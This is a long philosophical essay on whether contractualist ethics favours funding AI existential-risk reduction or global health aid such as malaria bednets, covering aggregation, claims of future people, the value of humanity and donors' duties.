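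Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, raises a more basic doubt about whether we know what the money would buy. Jones compares AI with COVID-19, when Americans facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent gave up about 4 percent of GDP. But in the pandemic they could see both the deaths and the cost of preventing them.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a similar chance of extinction fifty years later. But their planner values consumption into the infinite future, so the result doesn't show how much people now alive should give up for their own sake.

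Counting only the living can also favour taking risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence, if it doesn't kill them, would extend this to 1,400 years. Launching it then raises life expectancy if:

(1 − risk of death) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only twenty years, the limit would be 33 percent. In a talk on his earlier work, Jones (2025) reports that even quite risk-averse people would accept a 25 percent risk if AI halved death rates.

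These results count against giving up on AI altogether, and they make safety research more valuable. If survivors can expect 1,400 years, each percentage point of risk we remove adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy. But a child who escapes malaria could also live those years, so the promise of longer lives doesn't by itself favour AI safety over bed nets.

### When no adding is needed

Shulman and Thornley's case may not depend on the $646 billion total, which critics of aggregation will object to because it adds up hundreds of millions of tiny claims. If the costs and benefits are divided equally, each American pays about $1,200 over the decade and receives a benefit worth about $2,000. If the same people pay and gain, everyone has better prospects with the programme than without it. An official can then justify it to each citizen separately, as an ex ante theorist would justify a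 vaccination campaign.

Otsuka made a similar point to Francis about the hundred Texans and the eight million New Yorkers. Even someone who rejects all aggregation might let a government protect the New Yorkers, because a general policy of saving the greater expected number could be in each person's interest beforehand. Francis traces the idea to Taurek, who denied that the numbers count. This is probably the best argument for catastrophe spending that a contractualist could accept, since it doesn't require anyone to give something up for the sake of a total.

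In practice the shares won't be equal. A ninety-year-old man will probably not live to see most of the benefit, and a poor family may have better uses for $1,200. Taxing by income would help the family. The old man may still lose slightly, but his complaint about paying $120 a year is weaker than a young woman's complaint about an extra 0.055-point risk of death, so the programme also passes pairwise comparison.

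Slowing AI down is harder to defend in this way. If superintelligence would soon cure cancer, a delay might harm a dying patient far more than it benefits anyone else.

### Patients who are already ill

The argument so far compares the catastrophe programme with letting taxpayers keep the money. Once the government has collected the money, a dying patient can claim some of it. Treatment would give the patient nearly a whole life, about 1,800 times what any citizen gains from the programme. The programme is then no longer the best option for everyone, and a contractualist who compares claims in pairs must pay for the treatment first.

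A government might reply that it set its budget before anyone knew who would fall ill. At that point, each citizen should want the money to go wherever it buys the most life. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 per year of healthy life, their cautious 0.1-point reduction is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the programme costs. At $50,000, a threshold analysts often use for medical treatments in the United States, it would be worth about half the cost. Shulman and Thornley reject that threshold as arbitrary and out of date, and even at $50,000 a 0.5-point reduction would be worth well over the cost. So citizens choosing in advance might prefer the programme to very expensive treatments, but they should put cheap and effective ones first.

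Even a budget that everyone would have chosen can fail Frick's Decomposition Test, because officials would have to turn away someone who is already dying. Arthur's policy of funding research also failed the test.

### People outside the bargain

Children in Ituri also benefit if the United States makes a global catastrophe less likely, and they pay nothing for it. They can hardly object to the programme itself, but they can object that the money could have done much more for them. A bednet lowers a child's risk of death by about 0.83 percentage points, fifteen times as much as the cautious version of the programme does. Showing that the programme is in every American's interest does not answer this objection.

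The programme still does worse in this comparison when lives are added up across the world. Reducing the risk of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each, and a reduction of 0.5 points lowers the cost to $16,000 each. GiveWell's grant for nets in the Congo averts a death for about $4,100, though nets could absorb only a small part of $400 billion.

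Shulman and Thornley acknowledge in a note that there is a case for counting foreigners. But if we count them by what they would pay, we undervalue the poor. Lashkari cites research in which the value of a statistical life rises by 0.5 to 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in income. For someone with a hundredth of an average American's income, that value would be between $100,000 and $1 million. A 0.1-percentage-point reduction in that person's risk of death would then be worth between $100 and $1,000, compared with $10,000 for the American, even though both stand to lose a life. Willingness to pay, though a sensible guide when we ask people to buy their own safety, is a poor guide to whose safety a donor or a rich government should buy.

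### The private donor

Suppose a donor gives $5,000 to the programme, and we credit the gift with a proportional share of the cautious estimate of its benefits. Americans together receive about $8,000 worth of safety, but each American's share is worth less than a hundredth of a cent. The donor pays the full $5,000 and gets the same share as everyone else. Shulman and Thornley see this as a collective action problem, in which few people would benefit from working for a safer world even though many would benefit from living in one.

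Taxes solve that problem because each citizen pays a little and benefits from everyone's payments. A gift doesn't solve it, because even a donor who is happy to lose $5,000 has to choose between nets and the programme, and the children who would have slept under the nets do worse if the programme gets the money. To put the programme first, the donor has to add up everyone else's tiny gains, which the appeal to each person's interest was meant to avoid.

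Shulman and Thornley hope that people who care about others will campaign for the government to act. A successful campaign would lead citizens to pay for their own protection, but the campaign itself needs money that could buy nets. According to Gilson, Jones suggests taxing the chips that AI companies use and spending the revenue on safety research, which would make the companies help pay to reduce a danger they create.

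## Whether contractualism can count the loss of humanity's future

If a catastrophe killed all of the roughly eight billion people alive, nobody would be born afterwards. The cost-benefit case for prevention counts only the deaths, but many longtermists think the loss of future generations is far greater.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everybody. He thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expects most people to disagree. With today's population of eight billion, the second war would kill only about 80 million more people than the first. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, adds that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early, but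 in that case other people will outlive them.

Some philosophers think humanity's survival matters because more people will then have good lives. Others think humanity is itself valuable and that we should conserve it. Contractualists have trouble with both views because only personal reasons count in Scanlon's test.

### What a contractualist can object to

In 2017 the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considered four reasons for thinking that human extinction would be wrong:

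1. Millions of possible people would never be born.
2. Civilisation and rational life would disappear.
3. People alive at the time would suffer or die.
4. People would also go through psychological traumas of various kinds.

She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. People who never exist bear no burden under any principle, so they can't reject one. The loss of civilisation gives someone a personal reason to reject a principle only if it makes their own life worse.

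For a contractualist, how wrong extinction is depends on how it happens. If a company builds an AI system that kills us all, each of us can object as strongly as to any other killing. If everyone freely decided to have no more children and nobody minded, no one would have grounds to object. A chemical that made everyone sterile would fall between these cases, since it would kill nobody but deprive many people of children they wanted.

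In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to Finneron-Burns and Frick, who both reject the view that extinction is wrong because potential people would never be born. They argue that neither theory rules out claims to exist. One way to make sense of such claims is Parfit's suggestion that existing can be good for someone even if never existing would not have been worse for them.

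But if possible people have claims to exist, a couple who decide against having a child deny someone a whole life. That person's claim seems as strong as a dying patient's, yet few people think the couple has wronged anyone. Defenders of claims to exist have to explain why these claims are much weaker than claims to stay alive.

Giving these claims full weight would change less than we might expect. Suppose again that $10 billion of AI safety work lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Each future person's chance of existing then rises by at most one point, no more than each living person gains, so pairwise comparison gives the same verdict as before. A partial aggregationist would count neither group's claims if a one-point gain is irrelevant. If it is relevant, the living have claims to 80 million expected lives, and 100 trillion future people have claims to a trillion more.

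### Choices that change who exists

We can harm people who don't exist yet. Parfit imagines a technician who fails to check a tank, so radiation leaks two centuries later and kills or injures thousands of people. If the same people would have been born had he checked it, then his mistake made them worse off, and it hardly matters that he made it before they were born.

Suppose a community chooses a cheap but risky energy policy over a safe one. The policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive children, so after two centuries everyone alive might be someone who would never have existed under the safe policy. If waste then leaks and kills thousands of people whose lives were worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off, because without it they would not have lived at all. The non-identity problem is that it seems obvious the community did something wrong,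 but it is hard to say who can complain.

Contractualists may be better placed than others to answer this. Rahul Kumar argues that we can wrong people without making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The victims of the leak could object that the community ignored the danger to whoever would live near the waste. Finneron-Burns also argues in her Oxford thesis, *What we owe to future people*, that contractualism can include future people and avoids the non-identity problem.

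### The chance that a particular person will exist

Rethink Priorities allows that possible people have claims, and treats them as if they were already there, waiting to find out whether they will exist. It notes that this is generous to longtermists, since many contractualists think future people have no claims to our help. Its objection is that any particular possible person is extraordinarily unlikely to exist.

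A man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime, and a woman has about 350,000 eggs. If a couple will have one child and every combination is equally likely, the chance that any particular possible child will be born is:

1 / (2,000,000,000,000 × 350,000) = 1 / 700,000,000,000,000,000

For someone born centuries from now, we must also multiply by the chance that their parents will ever exist and meet. The resulting claim is so small that the effectiveness of AI safety work makes no practical difference to it. Even if extinction were certain and a donor could prevent it, no possible person would have a claim worth more than one 700-quadrillionth of a life.

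But the same reasoning applies to children who will be born next year. Suppose a couple are about to conceive a child and the paint in the nursery is poisonous. A child will sleep in that room, but no particular possible child has a noticeable claim to have the paint removed. Together, the claims of all the possible children would equal the claim of one actual child, but contractualists who reject aggregation can't add them up.

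The argument also threatens the case for bednets. A net in Ituri protects children for about a year and a half, and it may reach a village many months after the donation. Some of the infants who will sleep under it have not been conceived when the donor pays, so on this reasoning they have practically no claim to it.

A forum commenter raised a similar point about people who already exist. A person might change in countless ways over the next year, so perhaps each possible future self has only a negligible claim too. Bob Fischer replied that somebody who changes is still numerically the same person. This is a good answer about adults, but it doesn't help with the commenter's other example, a firstborn son who was not yet any specific person while his parents were planning to have him.

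### Whoever will exist

Caspar Hare proposes a different way to think about future people. If a woman waits until she has recovered from an illness before conceiving, she doesn't benefit any particular child, because a different child is born. But her child, whoever that turns out to be, will be healthier. In the same way, we might owe justifications to future people under the description "whoever will exist", without fixing who they are.

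Rethink Priorities rejects this move. Contractualism is supposed to explain why we care about morality by pointing to the value we place on being able to justify ourselves to others. Most people don't care about justifying themselves to whoever might live in the far future. If wrongness depended on such justifications, it would be too remote from our actual concerns, and contractualism would lose one of its main attractions.

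This reply is not convincing. The alternative is justifying ourselves to one possible combination of sperm and egg, and most people care even less about that. Many also don't care about justifying themselves to parents in Ituri, but nobody in this debate concludes from this that the children there have weak claims. Scanlon's point was that we have good reason to want to justify ourselves to others, and people can have that reason even if they don't want to.

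Parfit's example of a camper who leaves broken glass in a wood is a useful test. To put numbers on it, suppose that a thousand children not yet conceived will play in the wood, and that exactly one will suffer an injury as bad for that child as losing a month of life. Burying the glass takes five minutes.

| Description of the child | Chance of injury | Claim to have the glass buried |
|---|---|---|
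| One particular possible child | at most 1 in 700 quadrillion | less than a billionth of a second of life |
| One of the thousand children, whoever they are | 1 in 1,000 | 43 minutes of life |
| Whichever child steps on the glass | certain | one month of life |

On the first description, five minutes of the camper's time outweigh every child's claim. Fischer says contractualists could still call it callous to leave the glass. But surely the camper owes it to the child to bury the glass, and contractualism is meant to explain duties of this kind.

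The third description gives the right answer, but ex ante theorists can't use it. "Whichever child steps on the glass" picks someone out by what will happen to them, just as "whoever the roulette wheel kills" does. An ex ante theorist who accepts the description of the child has no good reason to reject the one of the roulette victim.

The second description avoids both problems. It discounts a child's claim for the risk the child faces, but not for our uncertainty about who the children will be. Curran counts the inhabitants of Arthur's country in much the same way, by numbering them. This seems the best option for an ex ante contractualist. It means that people born in a thousand years have claims as strong as ours if we can change their prospects as much.

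A duty to whoever will exist can require us to leave the wood safe, but it still doesn't require us to prevent extinction for the sake of future people. "The thousand children who will play in the wood" describes somebody only if there will be children. If humanity dies out first, no one fits the description and no one has lost anything.

Curran avoids these questions by granting that future people have claims just as we do, and by assuming that our choices don't affect the size of the future population. Curran acknowledges that a complete contractualist account would need to deal with changes in population size. But if people who never exist have no claims, even fewer claims support longtermism, and longtermists would have to count the future in some other way.

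### What the living would lose

Samuel Scheffler suggests that the future matters a great deal to people who won't live to see it. He asks us to imagine learning that we will live out our normal lives, but that everyone on Earth will die thirty days after we do. Much of what we now do would seem much less worthwhile. We would struggle to see the point of looking for a cancer cure that might take a century to find, and even reading or writing novels might lose some of its appeal.

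If Scheffler is right, living people have personal reasons to want humanity to continue, and contractualists can count them. Despair at the approaching end would also be one of the psychological traumas Finneron-Burns lists. Toby Handfield, in a paper for the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, argues that the most important reasons for prolonging our species are partial ones like these, arising from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but Handfield expects these to eventually favour extinction, perhaps leaving our descendants with a tragic conflict between partial and impartial reasons.

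A sudden catastrophe would leave people no time to despair, but it would still ruin projects they had hoped others would continue. Suppose that this makes extinction twice as bad for each of us as an ordinary death. On the more promising of Rethink Priorities' figures, a living person's claim to work against extinction would still be over 1,200 times weaker than an Ituri child's claim to a net. But if each of us has a 10 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, safety work would need to remove about 4.1 percent of that risk to match the net, instead of 8.3 percent. Scheffler's point could therefore decide a close comparison, but most comparisons that critics of longtermism have in mind aren't close.

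### The value of humanity itself

Frick's 2017 paper on the survival of humanity gives a reason to prevent human extinction that doesn't depend on any individual's claim. Frick holds that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not just for what it does for anyone. It is special partly because of our capacities for language, rational thought, morality, art and science. On this view, we should respond to humanity's value by preserving it, much as we would preserve a great work of art or a natural wonder.

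Frick thinks we have reason to make humanity last in a flourishing state, but that this gives us no reason to make it more numerous at any one time. By contrast, if the only reason to avoid extinction were that more happy people would live, it would be just as good for many trillions of people to live all at once and then die out as for the same number to live over a much longer period.

Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, objects that the argument shifts between humanity and individual humans. We can respect the value of the Great Sphinx without building another. But humans die, so if we respect their value without creating more of them, humanity will end. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if somebody keeps planting trees. Frick can accept the comparison, since preserving a forest requires only enough new trees to replace the old ones, not as many as the land will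 hold.

It is harder to say what has to survive. Finneron-Burns describes three futures in which our species continues but much of what we value about it is gone:

- A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population.
- A virus destroys everybody's ability to reason.
- Everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a repressive world government.

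These cases suggest that by "humanity" we partly mean human abilities, achievements and flourishing. But if humanity consists of those things, it could continue without any humans. If AI systems killed us all and then produced great science and art, some of what Frick values might survive. The main objection to the takeover would then be that it killed eight billion people, whose claims against being killed don't depend on how we define humanity.

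Scanlon's contractualism leaves room for impersonal values such as humanity's survival. It covers only what we owe to one another, and Scanlon accepts that we also have reasons that don't come from any person's claim, such as reasons to protect natural wonders. An impersonal value can't itself be a ground for rejecting a principle, but it can matter indirectly. People who care about humanity's survival have a personal reason to object to a principle that would never let them do anything for it. That reason might entitle them to spend some of their money on it, but it is less likely to entitle them to let someone die, since that person has a much stronger personal reason to object.

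Humanity's survival might outweigh a person's claim to be saved, although we should save a visitor from a burning museum rather than a painting, however good. Many people would probably let one person die if that were the only way to stop humanity from ending, even if the end would be painless. The separateness of persons gives us no reason to object, because humanity's survival is a single value, not a sum of small benefits to different people.

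A donor can offer only a small chance of preserving that value. At the cost per death averted in the Congo, $1 billion spent on nets would save about 240,000 people. Greaves and MacAskill's minimum estimate is that the same sum spent on AI safety would lower existential risk by one in 100,000. If we set aside the claims of people now alive and weigh humanity's survival by its probability, it would have to be worth at least:

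240,000 × 100,000 = 24 billion lives

That is three times as many people as are alive today. If $10 billion would instead lower the risk by one percentage point, the survival of humanity would need to be worth only 240 million lives. Frick's value could then justify spending on AI safety, but few of us have a settled view on whether we should let 240 million people die to prevent a painless end to the species.

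### Keeping impersonal value out of the comparison

In August 2026, an entrant in an Effective Altruism Forum essay competition defended a principle called Cross-Category Irrelevance, which would make such calculations unnecessary. The competition addressed the worry that we know too little about the total effects of our actions to prefer any of them on impartial grounds. The entrant argued that we don't need to know the total, because some good effects can't compete with people's claims.

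The principle builds on Frick's later work on procreation. We have a reason to make sure that if we create someone, that person's life goes well. We can satisfy this reason by not creating anyone, just as we can avoid breaking a promise by not making one. The entrant therefore sorts consequences into two categories:

- Claims come from a being's interest in how it fares.
- Impersonal value includes the well-being that merely possible beings would enjoy if we created them.

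One principle is that no amount of impersonal value can outweigh a claim. It excludes impersonal value because of the kind of consideration it is, whereas Voorhoeve's rule excludes some claims because they are too weak. The principle still allows claims to be added together.

Suppose one energy policy prevents catastrophic warming at considerable expense, while another lets emissions continue and spends the savings on creating an enormous number of new minds with good lives. The entrant prefers the first policy, however many minds the second would create, because anyone who lives through the warming has a claim against it, while the minds have no claim to exist.

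This supports a duty not to impose foreseeable catastrophic harm on whoever lives in the future. The duty extends to AI, since an AI catastrophe would kill and injure people who have claims. The entrant thinks those claims can be strong even if a catastrophe is far from certain, but insists that our evidence of the danger must rest on mechanisms we understand. A safety project must also be shown to lower the risk, because it could accidentally raise it.

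The entrant accepts that if humanity ended gently and by universal consent, nobody would be wronged. More strangely, the principle implies that if we could prevent this ending only by giving someone a headache, that person's claim would take priority, because no amount of impersonal value can outweigh any claim. Yet governments tax people to preserve paintings and old buildings, and most of us think they may. It would be more plausible to say that impersonal value can outweigh small claims but never a claim to be saved from death, which would protect Arthur's patients just as well.

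The duty also applies more clearly to AI companies than to donors, because a company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on everyone, while a donor who buys bednets does not. The entrant argues that the duty requires action on climate change because we are already roughly on a path of unchecked emissions. Something similar could be true of a government that allows reckless AI development. The argument is harder to extend to a donor with $5,000 who has no part in building or regulating AI.

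Arthur would still have to decide how to weigh the claims of people who already exist. The entrant says in one place that claims add up as usual, and in another that claims of comparable strength do. Arthur should fund the research if all claims add up, but treat his patients if only comparable claims do.

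## Whether contractualism governs a donor's choice of cause

Arthur is giving away his own money. Many people think he could keep it without wronging anyone, and if they are right, it is puzzling how he could wrong his patients by giving it to AI research instead. Scanlon's theory may not cover the choice, because it is an account of what we owe to each other, which is only part of morality. Everson explains in *A Unified Moral Terrain?* that Scanlon doesn't expect contractualism to explain morality in the wider sense. Scanlon's example is our treatment of animals. They can't accept or reject principles, so we don't owe them justifications, but what happens to them still gives us reasons that it is "morally objectionable to ignore". Scanlon admits he has no account of this wider part of morality.

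Before we can use contractualism to tell donors where to give, we therefore need to answer three questions:

1. Do donors owe anybody aid?
2. If they give more than they owe, must they still give to whoever has the strongest claim?
3. Can something outside contractualism, such as the value of humanity's survival, override what they owe?

### Whether donors owe aid at all

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon defends a Rescue Principle, under which it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening, or relieve someone's dire situation, if we can do so by making a slight or moderate sacrifice. In the standard example, from Peter Singer, a child is drowning in a shallow pond and a passer-by can save the child by getting muddy. The child has a far stronger reason to reject a principle that lets people walk past than the passer-by has to reject one that requires a rescue.

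The Rescue Principle clearly covers Arthur's patients, who will die if he doesn't pay. It covers bednets less clearly, since most children who sleep under one would have survived anyway, although $6 is trivial compared with a one-in-120 chance of saving a child's life. It hardly seems to cover Arthur's research, which will almost certainly prevent nothing. But the principle covers only when we must help, not whom to help first when we can't reach everyone who needs it.

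Contractualism may also require a great deal of donors. A donor who has bought one net can buy another, and the next $6 is just as trivial compared with the next child's chance. In *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, Ashford (2003) argues that contractualist duties to help people in need are currently not much less demanding than utilitarian ones. According to Scanlon, Ashford considers this an appropriate response to the state of the world. Her objection is that contractualism would remain extremely demanding in any better world we could realistically bring about, whereas a plausible form of utilitarianism would not.

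Suppose we had eliminated malaria and extreme poverty, and saving Mary's life required a cure costing a billion dollars, or about three dollars from each of 330 million Americans. A utilitarian could let them keep the money, because the small pleasures it would buy add up to more than one life. A contractualist who refuses to add up small pleasures can't give this reason, and would have to ask everyone to pay for Mary, and then for the next patient like her.

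Scanlon resists the most extreme demands in his reply to a case of Parfit's. Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Most of us think Grey may refuse. But if we compare only these two losses, it seems White could reject any principle that lets Grey refuse. Scanlon answers that we have to consider what it would be like to live under a principle. If people had to give up an organ whenever someone else would benefit more from it, White might soon have to pass Grey's organ on to a third person. So White would gain less from this rule than he first thought, and he has the same reason as everyone else to want secure control over his own body.

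This reply is less useful to someone who wants to keep their money. A child we save from drowning or malaria stays saved, whatever other people may later demand. Scanlon accepts a duty to rescue in the pond case for this reason, and thinks the pull we feel to help people in a famine is best understood as the thought that we owe them more help. The duty is limited mainly because the need for rescue can recur. Someone who walks every day past a pond where unsupervised children often play might have to give up a lot, especially if other passers-by do nothing.

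Scanlon's remedy is for people to help arrange something better, such as a fence or a lifeguard. A fence lowers a small risk for many children, so contractualists can support prevention as well as rescue. But nobody thinks we should put up the fence before rescuing a child who is already drowning, and a donor can nearly always help someone in immediate danger.

Ashford's argument matters to the dispute about AI because it affects how much money donors are free to give to causes of their choice. If rich people owe most of what they could give, almost any gift to AI safety takes money they owe to somebody else, but if they owe a modest amount, they can pay it and still have money left for AI safety.

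### Giving more than one owes

Suppose a woman owes $5,000 a year to people in need and spends it on bednets. She has another $5,000, which she may keep or spend on a boat. It would be strange if she were allowed to buy the boat but not to give the second $5,000 to AI safety, since the children who need nets get none of that money either way.

Theron Pummer's *The Rules of Rescue* (2023) explains how a person can be free not to help, yet required to help well if they do. Suppose that three strangers are about to die. You can do nothing, save one of them and lose your legs, or save the other two and lose your legs. You may do nothing, because losing your legs is too much to ask. But if you are going to make that sacrifice, it would be wrong to save only one.

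Pummer distinguishes requiring reasons, which tend to make an act obligatory, from permitting reasons, which can stop an act being obligatory without counting in favour of any alternative. If you would lose your legs by helping, that loss is a permitting reason. It excuses you from helping, but it can't excuse you from saving two people instead of one, since you would lose your legs either way. Likewise, a donor's interest in her $5,000 permits her to keep it, but once she has decided to give it away, that interest no longer gives her a reason to pass over the strongest claims.

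Contractualists could similarly say that people have strong reason to reject a principle that would leave them unable to count on keeping what they own, but less reason to reject one about where to send money they are giving away anyway. Such a rule would take away their freedom to choose a cause, and Scanlon thinks we have reason to want to make such choices ourselves. But a child who needs a bed net has much more at stake than a donor who would like to choose.

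The woman has a better defence if the survival of humanity is one of her own projects. She is allowed to spend $5,000 on a boat because she wants one, so perhaps she is also allowed to spend it on AI safety because she cares deeply about humanity's survival. The children can hardly object more to this than to the boat. Arthur can't use this defence, because he has no attachment to either option and wants to know where his money should go.

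Pummer also recognises permissions based on autonomy. Someone may become a humanitarian doctor even if they would save more lives and be better off as a banker who gives money away, because the choice shapes their whole life. A researcher who chooses a career in AI safety could claim this kind of permission, but a donor who writes one cheque probably couldn't.

A duty to give well doesn't settle which gift is better. If we add up expected lives, the duty could require the woman to choose AI safety over nets. Pummer adds up the reasons to save different people, though he is open to doing so only when the harms are similar enough. He is most confident about our reasons to help when our efforts will probably save lives, which is true of a large gift for nets but not of Arthur's research.

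Daniel Muñoz, in a review of Pummer's *The Rules of Rescue*, objects that the book's case for effective giving depends on a dispute it doesn't enter. Suppose one lottery gives Alan a 99 percent chance of being saved, and another picks two people at random out of ten billion and gives them a 99 percent chance of both being saved. Pummer thinks we have more reason to choose the second lottery. But an ex ante theorist who limits aggregation will choose the first, because it gives Alan a far larger chance of being saved than the second gives any one of the ten billion. On that view, a duty to give well would favour charities that help a few identifiable people over those that save the most lives. Pummer needs either an argument against the ex ante view or a reason for its defenders to give to effective charities too. Sinclair's *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others* raises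 a more general doubt about whether Pummer can defend effective altruism without relying on controversial moral theory.

A further permission in Pummer's account may let donors choose the smaller total. Suppose a rescuer can save either A's life, or B's life and C's finger. It seems permissible to save A, although the other option does slightly more. Pummer's explanation is that we have a permitting reason to save each particular person, which can make up for a small difference. To illustrate, let the requiring reason to save a life have a strength of 100 and the one to save a finger a strength of 1, and let the permitting reason to save A have a strength of 10:

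- A's life against B's life and C's finger: 100 + 10 against 100 + 1, so we may save A
- A's life against two lives: 100 + 10 against 200, so we must save the two

If these permissions add up across people, the permissions to treat Arthur's ten patients have a combined strength of 1,100. He may then treat them when the research would save up to eleven expected lives, but not when it would save fifty.

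Kirsten Mann and a co-author argue in *Aggregation and Permitting Reasons* (2025) that it is harder than Pummer suggests to reconcile these permissions with partial aggregation and with the rest of his account. They find the idea interesting but think he has more to do to make it plausible. The example shows one difficulty. If a finger is too minor to count next to a life, partial aggregation already lets us save A, so we don't need the permission to explain why we may. If the finger does count, we need to know how strong the permissions are and whether they add up, and the answers could make a large difference to a donor choosing between thousands of people.

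### Whether other values can override what we owe

Rethink Priorities acknowledges in a note that Scanlon's theory covers only part of morality, but adds that if we owe it to others to favour global health over existential risk, "that's enough for practical purposes". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed, arguing that practical decisions depend on what we ought to do all things considered, and that a theory that leaves out animals and overall value is not a serious candidate for settling that. The commenter said they would become "an amoralist of a sort" if contractualism were the true account of morality, because other things matter far more than what we owe to each other.

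Bob Fischer gave two possible answers. The first is that what we owe to one another is all of morality. This would settle the matter, but it means giving up Scanlon's view of animals, and torturing a stray cat for fun would be morally wrong only if some human being had grounds to complain. Few people who find contractualism attractive as an account of promises and rescues will want to extend it that far.

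Fischer's second answer is that what we owe to one another already takes the rest of morality into account, and so should come first when we decide what to do. A promise shows how this might work. If I have promised to meet you for lunch and find an injured dog on the way, you couldn't reasonably insist that I leave it there. The dog's suffering already affects what I owe you, so I needn't weigh it against my promise a second time.

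But if other values can change what we owe, we have to consider them before we decide that Arthur owes his patients the treatment. Perhaps a patient's claim lapses when the alternative is to protect humanity's survival, as your claim to my company at lunch lapses when the dog needs help. Fischer's answer changes the stage at which we compare the two, but it rules out this possibility only if we have already shown that the patient's claim is strong enough to hold.

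So neither answer shows that aid we owe takes priority over preventing a catastrophe. Scanlon describes moral standards as "normally overriding", which leaves room for exceptions, and he thinks it makes sense to ask what reason we have to do what we morally ought to do. Someone could grant that justifying ourselves to others is an important reason and still wonder whether it always outweighs other reasons.

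Defenders of existential risk reduction must do more than point this out. They must also say which value outweighs the patients' claims. If they appeal to the deaths of eight billion people, a contractualist will reply that those people's claims have already been counted and found too weak, and that calling the same deaths a loss of overall value means adding up losses across people, which contractualists reject. A pluralist like Frick, who thinks total well-being gives us reasons of its own, can accept this addition. Anyone else has to appeal to something that isn't a sum of people's losses, such as the value of humanity itself, and show that it still outweighs the patients' claims when a gift has only a tiny chance of protecting it.

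### Wrong, or merely not required

Curran reaches a strong conclusion about Arthur. He is obliged to treat his patients, so it would be wrong for him to fund the research. A weaker conclusion is that nothing requires him to fund it. The two conclusions need different premises:

| Premise | Needed to show that funding the research is not required | Needed to show that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People's claims to the research don't oblige Arthur to fund it | yes | yes |
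| Nothing outside contractualism obliges him to fund it | yes | yes |
| He owes the patients his money, or must follow the strongest claims if he gives it away | no | yes |
| Nothing outside contractualism justifies him in funding the research anyway | no | yes |

The weak conclusion is enough to reject stakes-sensitivity, the view that donors ought to choose something close to the best option. It is also fairly easy to reach, since someone who thinks charity is always optional can accept it without any view about aggregation. But on that view, donating bed nets is optional too, and the donor has no reason to prefer it.

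We need the strong conclusion to criticise someone for choosing to fund AI safety. It is most plausible for Arthur, who can see ten people who will die without his help and has no competing duty or project. It is much less plausible for the woman who has already bought $5,000 worth of nets, unless every further dollar she donates must go to the people with the strongest claims.

Rethink Priorities sets aside whether philanthropists have any obligations about how they give, and argues only that if they do, those obligations favour charities like the Against Malaria Foundation. Yet it also concludes that if contractualism is true, it would often be "wrong to maximize EV" (expected value), which follows only if donors have such obligations.

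### Injustice and special ties

A donor may owe some people more than others because of a past wrong or a relationship. But in Rethink Priorities' example, a man who broke a woman's window should still save a dying stranger before repairing it, and she would probably be wrong to insist on the repair.

This shows that claims of justice don't always come first, but a window matters so much less than a life that we learn little about closer cases. If the man had poisoned the woman, and both she and the stranger would die without the only antidote, most of us would say he should give it to her. Wronging someone can therefore strengthen their claim, though it is hard to say by how much.

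The answer could matter to someone who became rich by building dangerous AI. Suppose the founder of an AI company pays for a fifth of the illustrative $10 billion safety programme, a gift that does about a quarter as much for each person as a net does for a child in Ituri. If the people he has endangered have claims on him more than four times as strong as a stranger's for the same benefit, he should fund AI safety, even if we compare claims in pairs. This argument doesn't apply to an ordinary donor, who hasn't endangered anyone in this way.

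Special ties do not justify choosing AI safety over bed nets in Ituri, even though AI safety protects the donor's own family and the nets do not. A $5,000 gift to AI safety gives the donor's daughter only a five-in-a-billion chance of being saved. Her claim would have to count about 1.65 million times as much as a stranger's to match the claim of a child who needs a net. Parents may favour their own children, but not to that extent.

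In Pummer's account, personal ties mainly affect how much we are required to give. If we take on commitments voluntarily, for example by joining a pickleball club, we may have to bear their costs on top of what we owe to strangers. But we don't choose our parents, so paying a parent's medical bills can reduce how much we are required to give.
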